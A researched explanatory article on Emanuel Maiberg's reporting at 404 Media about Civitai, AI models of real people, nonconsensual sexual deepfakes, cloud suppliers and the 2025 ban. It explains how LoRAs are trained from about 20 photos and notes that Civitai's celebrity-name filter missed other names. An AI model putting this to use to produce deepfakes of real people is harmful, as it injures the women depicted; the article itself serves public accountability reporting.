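# Emanuel Maiberg's reporting on deepfakes, AI slop and the AI industry at 404 Media

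## Who Emanuel Maiberg is and how he reports on AI

Emanuel Maiberg is a technology journalist and one of the four founders of 404 Media, a news site owned by its reporters. Since the site opened in August 2023, he has written mostly about how people use artificial intelligence. His subjects include the trade in AI models that reproduce real people, apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, AI-written books, and the copying of other people's work to train AI systems. At the launch, he told the New York Times, as quoted by Jewish Business News, that 404 Media was a website "by humans for humans" that focused on how technology affects people rather than on the business of technology.

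### From Motherboard to 404 Media

Maiberg covered video games "for years and years", he said on a podcast excerpted in Grayson (2024), *The Ups And Downs Of Growing An Independent News Site*. *Emanuel Maiberg*, a promotional biography from his speaking agency, BrightSight Speakers, says he then spent the better part of a decade at Motherboard, the technology section of the media company Vice. It also mentions a Writers Guild award nomination for his story on Pornhub's part in popularising a studio accused of sex trafficking. By 2023 he and the editor-in-chief, Jason Koebler, were Motherboard's top two editors, according to The Daily Beast's *Ex-Vice Staffers Launch New Tech Outlet Weeks After Bankruptcy Sale*.

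Vice was by then collapsing. Investors had once valued the company at $5.7 billion, TheWrap noted, but it filed for bankruptcy in May 2023, and its lenders bought it that summer for about $350 million. By Maiberg's account, the newsroom met every target in the last years and lost people anyway. Management would announce that a deal had fallen through in an unrelated part of the company, and five of his colleagues would have to go. The bankruptcy filings then showed that several executives had collected large bonuses while the company faltered. Samantha Cole, a senior editor at Motherboard, told the Columbia Journalism Review that this helped push the group to leave (*404 Media and the hopes of worker-owned journalism*, 2024).

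Koebler and Maiberg resigned at the start of August 2023. They launched 404 Media on 22 August with Cole and Joseph Cox, a senior writer who covered hacking. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, later wrote in its report of an awards evening that all four were "out of a job" when Vice went bankrupt. The founders say they quit, and the dates support this, since the two editors left almost three months after the bankruptcy filing. Cole told Study Hall in *Q&A With Samantha Cole, Co-Founder of 404 Media* that they feared layoffs and did not want to wait for them.

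### Who pays for 404 Media

The founders own the site through a company called Dark Mode LLC, according to the Wikipedia article *404 Media*. Each put in about $1,000 for a domain name, email accounts and publishing software, and they lived on savings at first, as 404 Media (2024) recounted on its first anniversary. They took no venture capital. In their launch statement, they blamed the failure of earlier media start-ups on investment at absurd valuations and on overheads higher than any reporter could bring in, and proposed to "pay journalists to do journalism". A subscription cost $10 a month or $100 a year. Advertising, podcast sponsorship and merchandise bring in smaller sums.

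How well this works is hard to measure from outside. Six months in, the founders said the site was profitable but declined to give figures, according to MediaPost's *404 Media Says It Is Profitable Six Months In*. In April 2024, CJR found that the four met every month to decide what they could afford to pay themselves, and that Koebler's income from the site had only just begun to cover his rent. Margot Susca, who studies the economics of news at American University, warned in the same article that excellent reporters may know nothing about running a company, but she would still bet on one of the worker-owned sites to outlast one owned by private equity.

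A year later, in April 2025, 404 Media (2025) said that "thousands of individual subscribers" supplied the vast majority of its revenue. Growth had slowed because some readers who had lost their jobs or expected to lose them were cancelling. The company has stayed small, with a handful of regular contributors besides the founders, among them the science writer Becky Ferreira and the reporter Matthew Gault. Maiberg was still answering customer-support emails himself in August 2025. Since late 2024, the magazine Wired has republished some of 404 Media's stories. In August 2026, just before the third anniversary, Koebler wrote in 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that the company was "extremely working". The anniversary post of September 2026, 404 Media's *We Are Going to Be Okay* (2026), reported two sold-out events in New York but gave no revenue figure or subscriber count. All four founders were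 still signing the site's announcements at the end of November 2026.

### What AI does to the outlet's own readership

404 Media depends on subscriptions, so it has a direct interest in how AI companies and search engines treat journalism. A typical subscriber comes across a story, gives an email address to read it, receives the newsletter for a while, and eventually decides to pay. This can't happen if the reader never reaches the site. In January 2024 the founders found that spam sites were publishing AI rewrites of their articles and that Google Search ranked some of the copies above the originals.

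That same month, they began requiring readers to provide an email address. In *We Need Your Email Address*, a notice that all four founders signed, Koebler (2024) explained that social networks were fracturing, AI spam was crowding out real articles in Google's results, and the outlet needed a way to reach readers that no other company controlled. Registration also keeps out some of the bots that copy articles. By the first anniversary, the founders were calling discoverability their biggest challenge. They complained that search engines indexed the site badly while putting AI answers on their own front pages. Maiberg also told the journalism site Nieman Lab, "We see how Google is degrading in quality." The founders have responded by relying on word of mouth, and in 2025 they began rewarding readers who recruit their friends.

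404 Media competes for attention with some of the things it reports on. When Maiberg writes about machine-written articles or the use of journalism as training data, he has first-hand evidence of the harm and a commercial reason to find it. The concern about bias is much weaker for his reporting on sexual deepfakes, where the site has no business of its own to protect.

### His beat and his colleagues' beats

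Maiberg describes himself on 404 Media's staff page as interested in "little known communities and processes that shape technology, troublemakers, and petty beefs". His colleagues' entries are more specific. Koebler has covered subjects including the right to repair one's own devices and the ticket-resale industry. Cole writes about the adult industry, fandoms and online subcultures. In 2017 she was the first journalist to uncover deepfakes, the AI-made videos that put one person's face on another's body. Cox investigates surveillance, data brokers and telecoms companies.

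All four beats include AI, and Maiberg's AI coverage is close to Cole's. On launch day he published an investigation of Civitai, a site where users share AI models, some of which reproduce the likenesses of real people. His colleagues reported other AI stories associated with the outlet. Koebler, for example, did most of the reporting on "Shrimp Jesus", the AI-made pictures of Christ merged with shellfish that spread across Facebook in 2024. The founders' anniversary posts list such stories as joint achievements, without bylines, so it is easy to credit Maiberg with too much. His author page, 404 Media's *Emanuel Maiberg*, listed 411 posts around the second anniversary, including notes that the founders wrote together.

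### The technology in his stories

An image generator is a program that turns a written description into a picture. Developers train it on a huge collection of captioned images, mostly taken from the web. Most of the generators Maiberg has covered use diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to a picture, like static on an old television, and have the model estimate that noise, using the caption as a clue. They then adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference between the estimate and the actual noise. After a vast number of these corrections, the model can start with pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by the user's description, until it produces a picture that fits.

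A general model of this kind can often draw film stars, because the web holds thousands of captioned photographs of them. But it has no usable record of a private person. Somebody can add that person by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of pictures so that it reliably reproduces one face, one drawing style or one sexual act.

The common lightweight form is a LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. One layer of a model may hold a table of weights with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, or a million numbers. A LoRA keeps those weights fixed and adds the product of two thin tables, for instance 1,000 by 8 and 8 by 1,000, which together hold only 16,000 numbers. The resulting file is small enough for people to post, download and combine with others easily. Once one hobbyist has trained a LoRA on a woman's face, thousands of strangers can use it without photographs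 of her or any skill in training models. A site that hosts such files therefore matters more than any single user of it.

It is even easier to use a nudify app, an app or site that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. The software keeps the face and generates a body, so the picture doesn't show the person's real body, but people who see it recognise the face. Both methods produce nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, which here means sexual images or videos of real people made or altered with AI without their consent. If the person is a child, the image may legally be child sexual abuse material (CSAM).

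AI slop is low-quality text, images, audio or video generated with AI and published in bulk, usually for money or attention. Each item costs almost nothing to make, so a publisher can profit even if nearly all of them fail. Scraping is the automated copying of web pages or files in bulk, in these stories mostly to train AI models. The two are connected because people whose articles and pictures are scraped to train a model then have to compete with its output.

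### How he works

Most of Maiberg's AI stories begin inside the groups where people use the tools. He watches servers on Discord, a chat service, and channels on Telegram, a messaging app, where users post what they have made, ask for help and share ways to get around companies' filters. The founders promised this approach in their launch statement, which called it "local reporting from the internet" and argued that women whose likenesses are stolen understand the technology's effects better than an AI start-up does. The method is good at showing that a practice exists and how its participants talk about it, but much weaker at measuring its scale. For example, 404 Media reported in 2025 that 100,000 people were using a Telegram bot that made nonconsensual sex videos, but the number of users doesn't show how many videos they made or how many people the videos depicted.

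He also tests the products. 404 Media lists "testing out a sketchy AI-image service and then reporting on it" among its regular expenses. A test shows whether a filter works on a given day, which a company's published policy cannot do. It doesn't show how often the filter fails for other users, and readers who repeat the test may get a different result because the company can change the product at any time.

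Internal documents and data, usually from sources, fill some of these gaps. The founders also credit readers' tips with some of their best stories. Protecting sources costs money. In 2025, 404 Media told subscribers that they had in effect paid for the lawyer who fought off a subpoena from the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, for its sources on one article.

Maiberg tells the company concerned what he has found and publishes its response. This gives the company a chance to correct errors and establishes a date after which it can no longer claim ignorance. If it then deletes the material or changes its rules, he has a second story. A series of articles on his author page from the summer of 2025 follows this pattern, although it is about Tea, an app on which women warned each other about men they had dated, rather than AI. The first article reported that somebody had posted users' identity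 documents on the message board 4chan. The next drew on more than a million private messages that 404 Media had obtained from a second breach. A class action followed, and then a long investigation of the app's founder. Maiberg has returned to several AI companies in the same way, including Civitai, which he has covered for years.

### Recognition, and how far to trust the claims of impact

On 12 September 2024 the EFF gave 404 Media its Award for Fearless Journalism. EFF (2024) singled out three investigations. One exposed a feature of the New York subway's payment system that let stalkers follow people's movements, another covered a platform that people used to make nonconsensual pornography with AI, and the third covered dangerously inaccurate AI-generated books that Amazon then withdrew. The EFF campaigns on many of the subjects that 404 Media covers, so the prize is praise from an ally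 rather than an independent check of the reporting.

404 Media's claims about its own impact need more care, since the posts that list its successes also ask readers to subscribe. In 2024 the founders wrote that their work had "forced Microsoft" to stop people making explicit images of Taylor Swift with its tools. Their list for 2025 is longer and covers lawsuits, senators' letters and withdrawn products. The evidence for these entries varies a good deal. The city of Austin cited 404 Media's reporting when it banned the camera network Flock, but for the Telegram bot, the founders say only that Telegram shut it down after they published.

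## Civitai in 2023: a marketplace for AI models of real people

Maiberg has written about the model-sharing site Civitai since 404 Media's first day. Justin Maier, a developer in Boise, Idaho, opened the site in November 2022 with 50 models built on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights, so a person with a good enough graphics card could run it at home, fine-tune it and share the result. By March 2023, according to Maier, Civitai had a million users. Maiberg first reported on the files on the site, and by December he had also reported on the venture capital firm that funded it and the Seattle start-up whose software generated its images.

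### What the site offered in August

*Inside the AI Porn Marketplace Where Everything and Everyone Is for Sale*, published on 404 Media's launch day, described a catalogue with thousands of pornographic models. Those Maiberg singled out each produced a single pose, act or body part. Users had downloaded a model of women's genitals more than 75,000 times. Its creator had trained it on public pictures from Reddit and insisted that this broke no terms of service. The creator of another model, with 64,502 downloads, said it came entirely from freeze frames of professional adult actresses. Users reviewed the files as they would any free software, giving star ratings and complaining about faults, and at least one creator apologised and hoped to fix the problem in an update.

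Civitai also hosted models of specific real people. A user could combine one of these with a second model for a sexual act to generate a sexual image of that person. Civitai's rules forbade such images, but the site hosted both models needed to make them. Maiberg saw sexual images of celebrities, influencers, YouTubers and athletes made this way on Civitai, on its Discord server and elsewhere.

The sex workers whose photographs were used to make the pornographic models were victims too. Those who spoke to 404 Media said they were terrified of what this would do to their lives. Hany Farid, an image forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told the outlet that the problem was the same as with deepfakes six years earlier, but the tools had become easier to get and use. He said the threat had moved from people with a large digital footprint to "anyone with even a modest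 digital footprint", and that money now gave people another reason to make such images.

404 Media concluded that the problem was "far worse than has been previously reported". The download counts show strong demand for pornographic models, but not how many people combined those models with a real person's face. The evidence for that part of the claim is what Maiberg saw in the communities.

### Generation sites and rented computers

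A downloaded model still needs a powerful graphics card to run. Other sites let people generate images in a web browser instead, using computers the sites paid for. A week later, Maiberg covered one of them, Tensor.Art, in 404 Media's *Dragon Ball Z-Themed Competition Asks Users to Generate Images*. Tensor.Art had opened in May and combined a library of models like Civitai's with an online generator. It held contests to attract the people who made the models.

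In the contest that ran from 23 July to 5 August, creators earned one point whenever somebody generated an image with their model, and ten if that person had never used Tensor.Art before. First prize was a $1,600 graphics card of the kind people use to train such models. The top three were all already popular creators on Civitai. The only rule about content was that a model had to be original to Tensor.Art. The August contest barred "celeberities [sic] pornography", but the wording left it unclear whether celebrities and pornography were each allowed separately. 404 Media emailed to ask, but the message bounced.

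Mage Space was another generation site. 404 Media covered its Discord server in launch week, but the story was about extreme sexual fantasies rather than real people. Samantha Cole shared it in the Slashdot post *The Community Pushing AI-Generated Porn To 'the Edge of Knowledge'*, and it appears to be her work.

By the end of August, Maiberg could describe most of the chain. People copied pictures from Reddit and pornographic films, creators turned them into models, Civitai distributed the models, and generation sites let anybody use them. He didn't yet know who supplied the computers, and in the Tensor.Art story he asked readers to get in touch if they knew which cloud services Tensor.Art, Civitai and Mage Space used.

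### Andreessen Horowitz and the bounties

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an influential Silicon Valley venture capital firm, ranked Civitai seventh among the 50 most visited generative AI websites, based on traffic in June 2023. Olivia Moore, a partner at the firm, found this especially impressive because people mostly visited Civitai to download models and run them at home, and web traffic doesn't capture that use. 404 Media mocked the analysis for leaving out pornography, which it called a core use of the technology, citing several of Civitai's most popular models.

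In November Maiberg found signs that a16z had invested in Civitai, though the firm had announced no investment. Its website's jobs board for portfolio companies listed five openings at Civitai, all more than 30 days old. Maiberg wrote in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Invests in Civitai, Which Profits From Nonconsensual AI Porn* that a16z didn't answer his questions, but a Civitai employee told him over Discord that an announcement was coming. Minutes later, the company published one. A16z had led a $5.1 million funding round. Boing Boing (2023) joked about the "rushed-out investment announcement at a friendlier venue". The age of the job listings suggests that a16z was backing Civitai by mid-October at the latest, but doesn't show whether it invested before or after the August investigation.

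That same week, in 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*, Maiberg had reported on a new Civitai feature that let users request a model of a particular style, composition or person and offer a reward for the best entry. The reward was in Buzz, Civitai's virtual currency, which users could buy with real money. Many of the bounties asked for celebrities and social media influencers, nearly all of them women. One of them, the Instagram influencer Michele Alves, told 404 Media, "I don't know what measures I could take." She said people had misused her image for years, but this possibility had never crossed her mind.

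At least one request was for a woman with no significant public presence online. The man who posted it said she was his wife, according to DailyAI, but her Facebook account listed her as single. Bounties let someone who wanted sexual images of an acquaintance pay a stranger to train a model of her instead of having to train it himself.

Civitai replied that only 10 per cent of bounties involved the likenesses of real people, according to *Stable Diffusion Synthetic Media Hub Civitai Raises $5.1M* (2023). More than two years later, in the independent study *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) analysed all the publicly available bounty requests from the feature's first 14 months. Requests for adult content rose steadily until they made up the majority, and some users asked for explicit deepfakes despite the rules. These findings support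 Maiberg's view that pornography was central to the feature, but they don't refute Civitai's figure, since most adult requests need not name anyone.

### What OctoML's internal messages showed

OctoML ran other companies' AI models for them. Civitai had opened an image generator on its own site in September, so its users no longer had to download anything. When a user typed a prompt, Civitai sent it to OctoML, which generated the picture on Amazon's servers. On 5 December, Maiberg answered his question about cloud services in a report based on leaked internal OctoML documents, including messages from the office chat program Slack.

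In the documents, 404 Media saw prompts from Civitai's users that included several attempts to produce sexual images of children, along with nonconsensual sexual images of real people. OctoML's staff were also worried about images that nobody seemed to have asked for. A co-founder wrote that a short, innocent prompt had produced "unethical/shocking content", which he thought "could be categorized as child pornography". PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Dropped by Computing Provider Over Nonconsensual Nude Pictures* (2023) noted that the model that produced it was the third most downloaded on Civitai. It was supposed to be a "pretty SFW model", meaning mostly safe for work.

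OctoML employees debated the legal and ethical risks in a Slack channel about AI ethics. A summary of the report in the news digest Best of AI names co-founder Thierry Moreau among those who raised concerns. OctoML then decided to keep Civitai as a customer but stop advertising the relationship.

The phrase about child pornography in 404 Media's headline was a co-founder's judgement of what he had seen. No court had ruled on the images, and American courts had rarely considered how CSAM law applies to AI-generated pictures. The documents are much stronger evidence of what OctoML knew than of whether the images were illegal. Its staff had seen the problem and discussed the danger to the company, and its managers chose to carry on.

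### Four days in December

Civitai introduced two safeguards on the day the report appeared, according to *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, Maiberg's follow-up for 404 Media, to which Joseph Cox contributed. One blocked prompts that combined certain celebrities' names with sexual terms. The other used an embedding, a small file that changes a model's output, to steer the model away from drawing children. Civitai's software applied the embedding automatically when it detected a "mature theme or keyword" in a prompt. The company described it as extra protection against CSAM and promised only that it would work as far as the technology allowed. One user wrote on 5 December that they had noticed the file "last night", so Civitai may have uploaded it shortly before the report came out.

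On Thursday 7 December 404 Media tested the celebrity filter. It blocked "Taylor Swift nude" and "Miley Cyrus nude", but the generator still produced sexual images of other celebrities. A list of names will always miss some people, especially private people, whose names nobody would think to add. The embedding, which activated only when a prompt contained a mature keyword, would probably not have activated for the innocent prompt that OctoML's co-founder had complained about.

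OctoML took a blunter approach, filtering every image it made for Civitai and blocking anything sexually explicit, whether or not it showed a real person. When 404 Media tried the prompt "woman nude", it got only a notice that OctoML had blocked the image, with an invitation to complain to the company directly. A Civitai community manager called the filter "very conservative" and expected it to block harmless pictures too. 404 Media first reported that Civitai's generator had stopped working, then corrected this because only the model it had tried was down.

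OctoML at first indicated that it would keep working with Civitai, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. On Saturday 9 December, four days after the report, it told 404 Media that it was ending the relationship, citing its "commitment to ensuring the safe and responsible use of AI".

404 Media's claim to have caused the change is well supported here. OctoML had considered the same facts in private and decided to stay, but left within days of them becoming public. The effect on Civitai was much smaller. That Saturday morning, the site told its users it had found a possible new supplier and that "NSFW generation could be back as soon as tomorrow!"

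### Gamers' idle graphics cards

Maiberg wrote again about who owns the computers in April 2024, when he reported on Salad, a company whose clients included Civitai. Salad gave gamers Fortnite skins, Roblox gift cards and similar goods in exchange for the use of their graphics cards while they weren't playing. It rented this computing power to generative AI companies, and some of it was used to generate pornography.

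Salad didn't hide this, and gamers could refuse such jobs. But PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time* pointed out that the software accepted adult work by default. To refuse it, a gamer had to choose to configure the types of work manually and then untick a box. This step was easy to miss, so a teenager who wanted a Fortnite skin could let their computer be used to make pornography without noticing.

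In the opening of Maiberg's story about Salad, quoted in a gaming forum thread titled *Idle GPUs Are the Devil's Workshop*, 404 Media said it had seen no evidence that Salad's network had produced nonconsensual sexual images. This was technically possible, and one of Salad's clients had made such images before. The story is weaker evidence of harm than the OctoML report, but it helps explain why losing one supplier had so little effect on Civitai. Amazon or OctoML can refuse a customer, but that customer can still get processing power from a network of home computers, whose owners may not know what they are helping to make.

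### Maier's defence of open model sharing

Civitai declined to comment on 404 Media's follow-up. But it had hired a public relations firm, which offered Sharon Goldman, a senior writer at the technology site VentureBeat, an exclusive interview with Maier. Her article appeared on 6 December, the day after the OctoML report. The newsletter AIPressRoom reposted it under the title *Civitai founder champions open source, downplays AI deepfake porn*.

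Maier said that most of his users were enthusiasts who made anime characters, fan fiction, fashion and realistic portraits. In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai*, he told Goldman that he had grown up Mormon and didn't care for pornography himself. Yet he had chosen not to ban it. He cited the parable in the Gospel of Matthew in which a master stops his servants from pulling up the weeds in a field because they would uproot the wheat as well. He feared that a ban in the site's first months would have stunted the community.

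Maier also made a technical argument, which is better than the parable. Hobbyists who wanted better pornography trained models to draw bodies accurately. Others merged those models with their own, and the merged models drew better faces, hands and eyes in nonsexual pictures. All these abilities depend on the same weights, so removing one can damage the rest. Maier pointed to Stability AI, which had responded to criticism by retraining Stable Diffusion from scratch without most of the nudity in its data. The new model, he said, "could not render good looking people". He argued that volunteers had then pushed the technology further than a company with hundreds of millions of dollars.

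Maier said the company was doing its best to deal with abuse in a field that changed daily. Half of its 15 employees worked on moderation. It banned anyone who uploaded sexual images of minors at the first offence, used Amazon's image-recognition software to find violations, and had written its policies before 404 Media's stories appeared. He considered some of those stories misleading. They had put the share of explicit content at 60 per cent, based on a sample of 50,000 images from June 2023, when the generator was still in internal testing. By December, Civitai said, users were generating 3 million images a day, and "less than 20%" of what they posted was "PG-13" or above.

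He added that anybody could ask Civitai to remove a model of themselves, though few did. The company had taken down the bounty for Michele Alves without hearing from her, and it was working on a way for people to claim their own likeness.

In an update to her post, Goldman wrote that she had received "pretty interesting pushback" from 404 Media for agreeing to interview Maier after his company had approached her. She replied, "thanks for reading and sharing." The complaint is partly fair, since Civitai offered its "context and nuance" to a reporter who didn't normally cover the subject while declining to answer the one who did. But Goldman asked Maier why he hadn't simply banned pornography and deepfakes, and his answers are the fullest record of his reasoning. The article's weakness is that it reports the company's figures and assurances without testing them.

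### How the defence compares with Civitai's rules and features

Maier had a fair point about the 60 per cent figure, which came from a small, old sample. His own figure is limited too, because it counts only what users posted. An archived copy of the new embedding's page shows that by the evening of 5 December Civitai had applied it to more than 1.4 million images, each from a prompt flagged as having a mature theme or keyword. If the embedding had been in use for about a day, that was nearly half of the 3 million images users generated daily. The detector may have flagged many harmless words, but the number still suggests people were making far more sexual material than they displayed.

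Seven or eight of Civitai's 15 employees moderated content, or about one for every 400,000 images generated each day. They relied on software to flag images and on users, whom Civitai rewarded with Buzz for reporting violations. The embedding had been in place for two weeks when, on 20 December, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, singled out Civitai as a platform that lacked safeguards against making images of children, according to Fortune (2023).

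A Civitai representative also told Goldman that users could not create or post sexual images of real people on the site. But in 404 Media's test on 7 December, the generator produced such images of celebrities whose names weren't on the blocked list.

A wider gap in Civitai's rules was that they covered the pictures on the site, while much of the danger came from the models. To publish a model made for a bounty, a user had to attach at least three sample images, which the site's filters and sometimes a human moderator checked. Three inoffensive portraits would pass, even if the model could produce sexual images of the person when combined with a pornographic model. Only the person who posted a bounty could see the entries, so the man who asked for a model of his supposed wife would not have had to show anyone the result. Civitai had good reason to check models strictly before users downloaded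 them, because it conceded that it had no control over them afterward.

The right to ask for removal did little for someone in her position, who would first have to learn that the bounty existed, on a site she had probably never heard of. The number of requests Maier mentioned may have been small only because few people knew about the models.

His technical argument is persuasive about anatomy, and it gives a reason to tolerate pornographic models of invented people, but not to host a model of a particular woman's face, which doesn't help a generator draw hands. Some models of real people are harmless, such as those Maier made of each member of his family, but a site can ask for consent. Civitai could also set conditions on models when it wanted to. After Tensor.Art began its contests, Civitai held its own and required every entry to be safe for work. In 2025 it banned all models of real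 people, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported, and continued to host other models.

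## Civitai's 2025 ban on models of real people and what followed

In May 2025 Maiberg reported that people could use Civitai to make nonconsensual sexual videos of anyone for a small price. Civitai blamed a "configuration issue". By the end of the month, the site could no longer take card payments and had banned models of real people, which it had allowed since it opened.

Video generators had made this kind of abuse quicker. In 2023, someone who wanted sexual images of a private person first needed a LoRA of her. An image-to-video model animates a single photograph, which supplies the face, so the user only needs an add-on file for the sexual act. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a Reddit user who had seen clips made this way and estimated that a picture posted on Instagram could become a fairly realistic sex video within ten minutes.

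In late 2025 they searched Civitai, and a site that archives its models, for ten popular families of downloadable video generators. One family, Alibaba's Wan 2.x, produced 62 per cent of the results for sexual models. Civitai was also hosting thousands of LoRAs, add-on files that made video generators steadier or better at sexual content. These files don't need to contain anyone's likeness, so Civitai could ban every model of a real person and still supply most of what a user needs to make a sexual video of one.

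### April and May 2025

Civitai had been tightening its rules for nine months before the ban. In August 2024 it prohibited bounties for depictions of real people, according to Ghosh and colleagues, but users kept posting them. On 23 April 2025 it banned images of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people, and fetishes involving urine, vomit or diapers. It also stopped users earning money from content that showed real people and made that content harder to find. Civitai told users that "some things have to change in order to continue operating", 404 Media reported in *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

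These concessions didn't satisfy the payment companies. On Monday 19 May, Civitai announced that it would "pause" card payments from that Friday. Users would then be unable to start a membership or buy the site's currency, Buzz, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. On 23 May, Civitai announced a ban on all models of real people. It hid the models from the public and said it would delete them after giving uploaders a short time to retrieve their files.

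### What pushed Civitai to act

Civitai attributed the ban to pressure from payment companies and to new AI laws in the United States and Europe. In Maiberg's 27 May story, 404 Media said its own reporting was also a reason.

The first reason is easy to believe, because Civitai had spent a month rewriting its rules to please the payment companies and announced the ban on the day card payments stopped. The legal reason is also plausible. President Trump had signed the Take It Down Act that same week, although it covers published images rather than the models that make them. An Arkansas law of April 2025 was more relevant to Civitai's business. Kamachee and colleagues explain that it lets the state's attorney general sue the provider of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the provider lacked reasonable safeguards.

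The evidence for 404 Media's influence is weaker. The outlet had covered Civitai for almost two years, including its payments. It found that Stripe, a payment processor whose rules forbid "adult content and services", was doing business with Civitai and Mage Space. (404 Media disclosed in the same article that it collects its own subscriptions through Stripe.) Any payment company worried about its reputation could therefore read about the problem.

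But that doesn't show that the stories caused the cut-off. Leaked messages settled that question in OctoML's case, but the payment company's internal discussions about Civitai aren't public. Maiberg was also no longer the only person documenting the problem, since Oxford researchers published a large study of Civitai in the same month. His reporting probably added to the pressure, but the payment companies were the ones that could stop Civitai's income.

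### Counting the models

For their Oxford study, *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the public data on every Civitai model that its creator had tagged "Celebrity". By the end of 2024 there were 34,439 such models, with almost 15 million downloads. Four-fifths of the models were LoRAs.

For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they had to infer the models' purpose from tags and descriptions. About one in seven models were tagged "sexy", but only 46 were tagged "nsfw". Civitai's rule against sexual images of real people gave creators a reason to be discreet, but some were open about the purpose. The creator of a model of one adult performer wrote in its description that it was trained on explicit pictures and tended to produce them.

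Some of the subjects were not famous. More than 1,000 of the models had tags for Instagram, and one depicted a person with fewer than 10,000 followers there. One user had uploaded 975 models, and about half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one.

The team examined 15,349 reasonably popular files on Civitai and Hugging Face, another site for sharing AI models. Each file's name mentioned Stable Diffusion or Flux, a newer image generator. About 2,080 were models of identifiable people, and 96 per cent of these depicted women. Flux appeared in August 2024, and by December, 44 per cent of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai were of real people. Many creators said they had needed only about 20 pictures to train a model. According to one online tutorial, the training would take 15 minutes on a powerful consumer graphics card.

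After Maiberg reported the ban, a researcher at the University of Zurich sent him a second set of data. It matches the data analysed in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinić, 2026), which covers more than 40 million images and 230,000 models from Civitai, with Civitai's own ratings. In July 2025, Maiberg used the data he had been sent to check Maier's December 2023 claim that less than 20 per cent of posted content was "PG-13" or above. According to the researchers, 56 per cent of the images were already rated not safe for work by October 2023. Maier's category also included PG-13 content, so Maier's figure should have been higher than 56 per cent.

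In the 404 Media podcast episode *The AI Exodus Begins*, Maiberg said that a graph of the data showed adult content at about 90 per cent by the end of 2024. He called the research "very validating" because he had previously been able to describe only what he saw when he opened the site. Maier stood by his earlier figure but conceded that people had begun to use Civitai differently around the start of 2024.

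The Zurich team had also saved each model's address, so they could check which ones disappeared after the ban, and more than 50,000 had. Maiberg concluded that tens of thousands of people had AI models made of them, but the data don't establish this because they are counts of models, and popular celebrities had several each.

Ghosh and colleagues counted requests instead. Of the 4,847 bounties they collected, 323 were for real people, and 289 of those were for women. That is just under 7 per cent of the total, so Civitai's 2023 claim that a tenth of bounties involved real people was, if anything, too high. But the researchers could only collect bounties that were still public. They classed 24 of the 323 as sexual and may have missed some, because the AI model they used for sorting would not process the most explicit pictures and sorted those bounties from the text alone.

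Civitai was meant to display a notice on requests for real people, stating that only work-safe images were allowed and explaining how the person depicted could have the request removed. The notice was missing from 10 of the 24 sexual requests and about one in seven of the others.

### Where the copies went

Civitai's users organised on Discord and began saving the models earlier in May, when Civitai indicated that payment companies would force it to change its rules. They worked much faster once it announced the ban. They uploaded the copies to Hugging Face, a company worth several billion dollars, and somebody built a website where a user could paste in a model's old Civitai address and get a link to the new copy. Maiberg had the Zurich team's list of old addresses, and in mid-July he reported in 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that more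 than 5,000 of the banned models were available again.

Hugging Face presented itself as an ethical AI company and had answered Maiberg's emails in the past. This time it didn't respond, though he tried several times and was willing to supply the links. He said on the podcast that the company had no specific rule against models of real people, only vague language about consent. But its content policy prohibited "content published without the explicit consent of the people represented", and Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford thought that every model of an identifiable person they had found on the site probably violated it. If they were right, Hugging Face already had a rule that covered these models and wasn't enforcing it.

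Hugging Face later removed some of the models, but slowly. Kamachee and colleagues write that some stayed up for nearly five months despite repeated requests. They credit this figure to Maiberg's July story, but that story can't be the source because it appeared less than two months after the ban.

Other users planned to move to Civitai's rival Tensor.Art, which offered a tool that automatically imported a creator's Civitai models. In July, Tensor.Art disabled the tool and "temporarily" restricted pornography and depictions of celebrities. Like Civitai, it blamed payment processors, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*.

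An archive site with no published content rules has proved more durable. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) describes how it works. The archive lists each model's description and links to copies of the file, which volunteers store mainly on Hugging Face. The researchers traced 3,820 such files to 424 Hugging Face accounts. Four-fifths of the folders that held them had no description or a blank one. Hugging Face relies heavily on users to report bad content, and an unlabelled folder gives them little indication of what it contains.

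Wang and colleagues found 8,318 models on the archive that advertised a harmful use, mostly sexual, and 997 of these had already disappeared from Civitai. Many of the archive's entries date from 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai announced its new rules on incest and other content. The archive only collects models from elsewhere, so a spike on one day looks more like a bulk import by the people who run it. The researchers, however, call it a migration and suggest that developers were choosing a more tolerant host. Either way, the copying was under way a month before Civitai banned models of real people.

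People who make fake nudes rely on this public archive. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan users, found that 864 of the sexual models they shared, about 60 per cent, were LoRAs of specific people. Nearly all the sexual models came through the archive. Of the models there, 63 per cent had disappeared from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. The study concludes that hosts should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication, because deleting them afterwards achieves little.

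### What the deletions achieved

That conclusion is right about the determined users of 4chan, but it may underestimate the ban's effect on everyone else. In July 2025 Maiberg reported about 5,000 copies on Hugging Face, a tenth of the models Civitai had removed. The rest may have survived in private collections or on other sites, but a casual user could no longer find them by searching Civitai for a name.

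Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles can be useful even when people can get around them. They cite evidence that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, even though anybody could still find a free copy with some effort. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so a small obstacle may stop a fair number of them.

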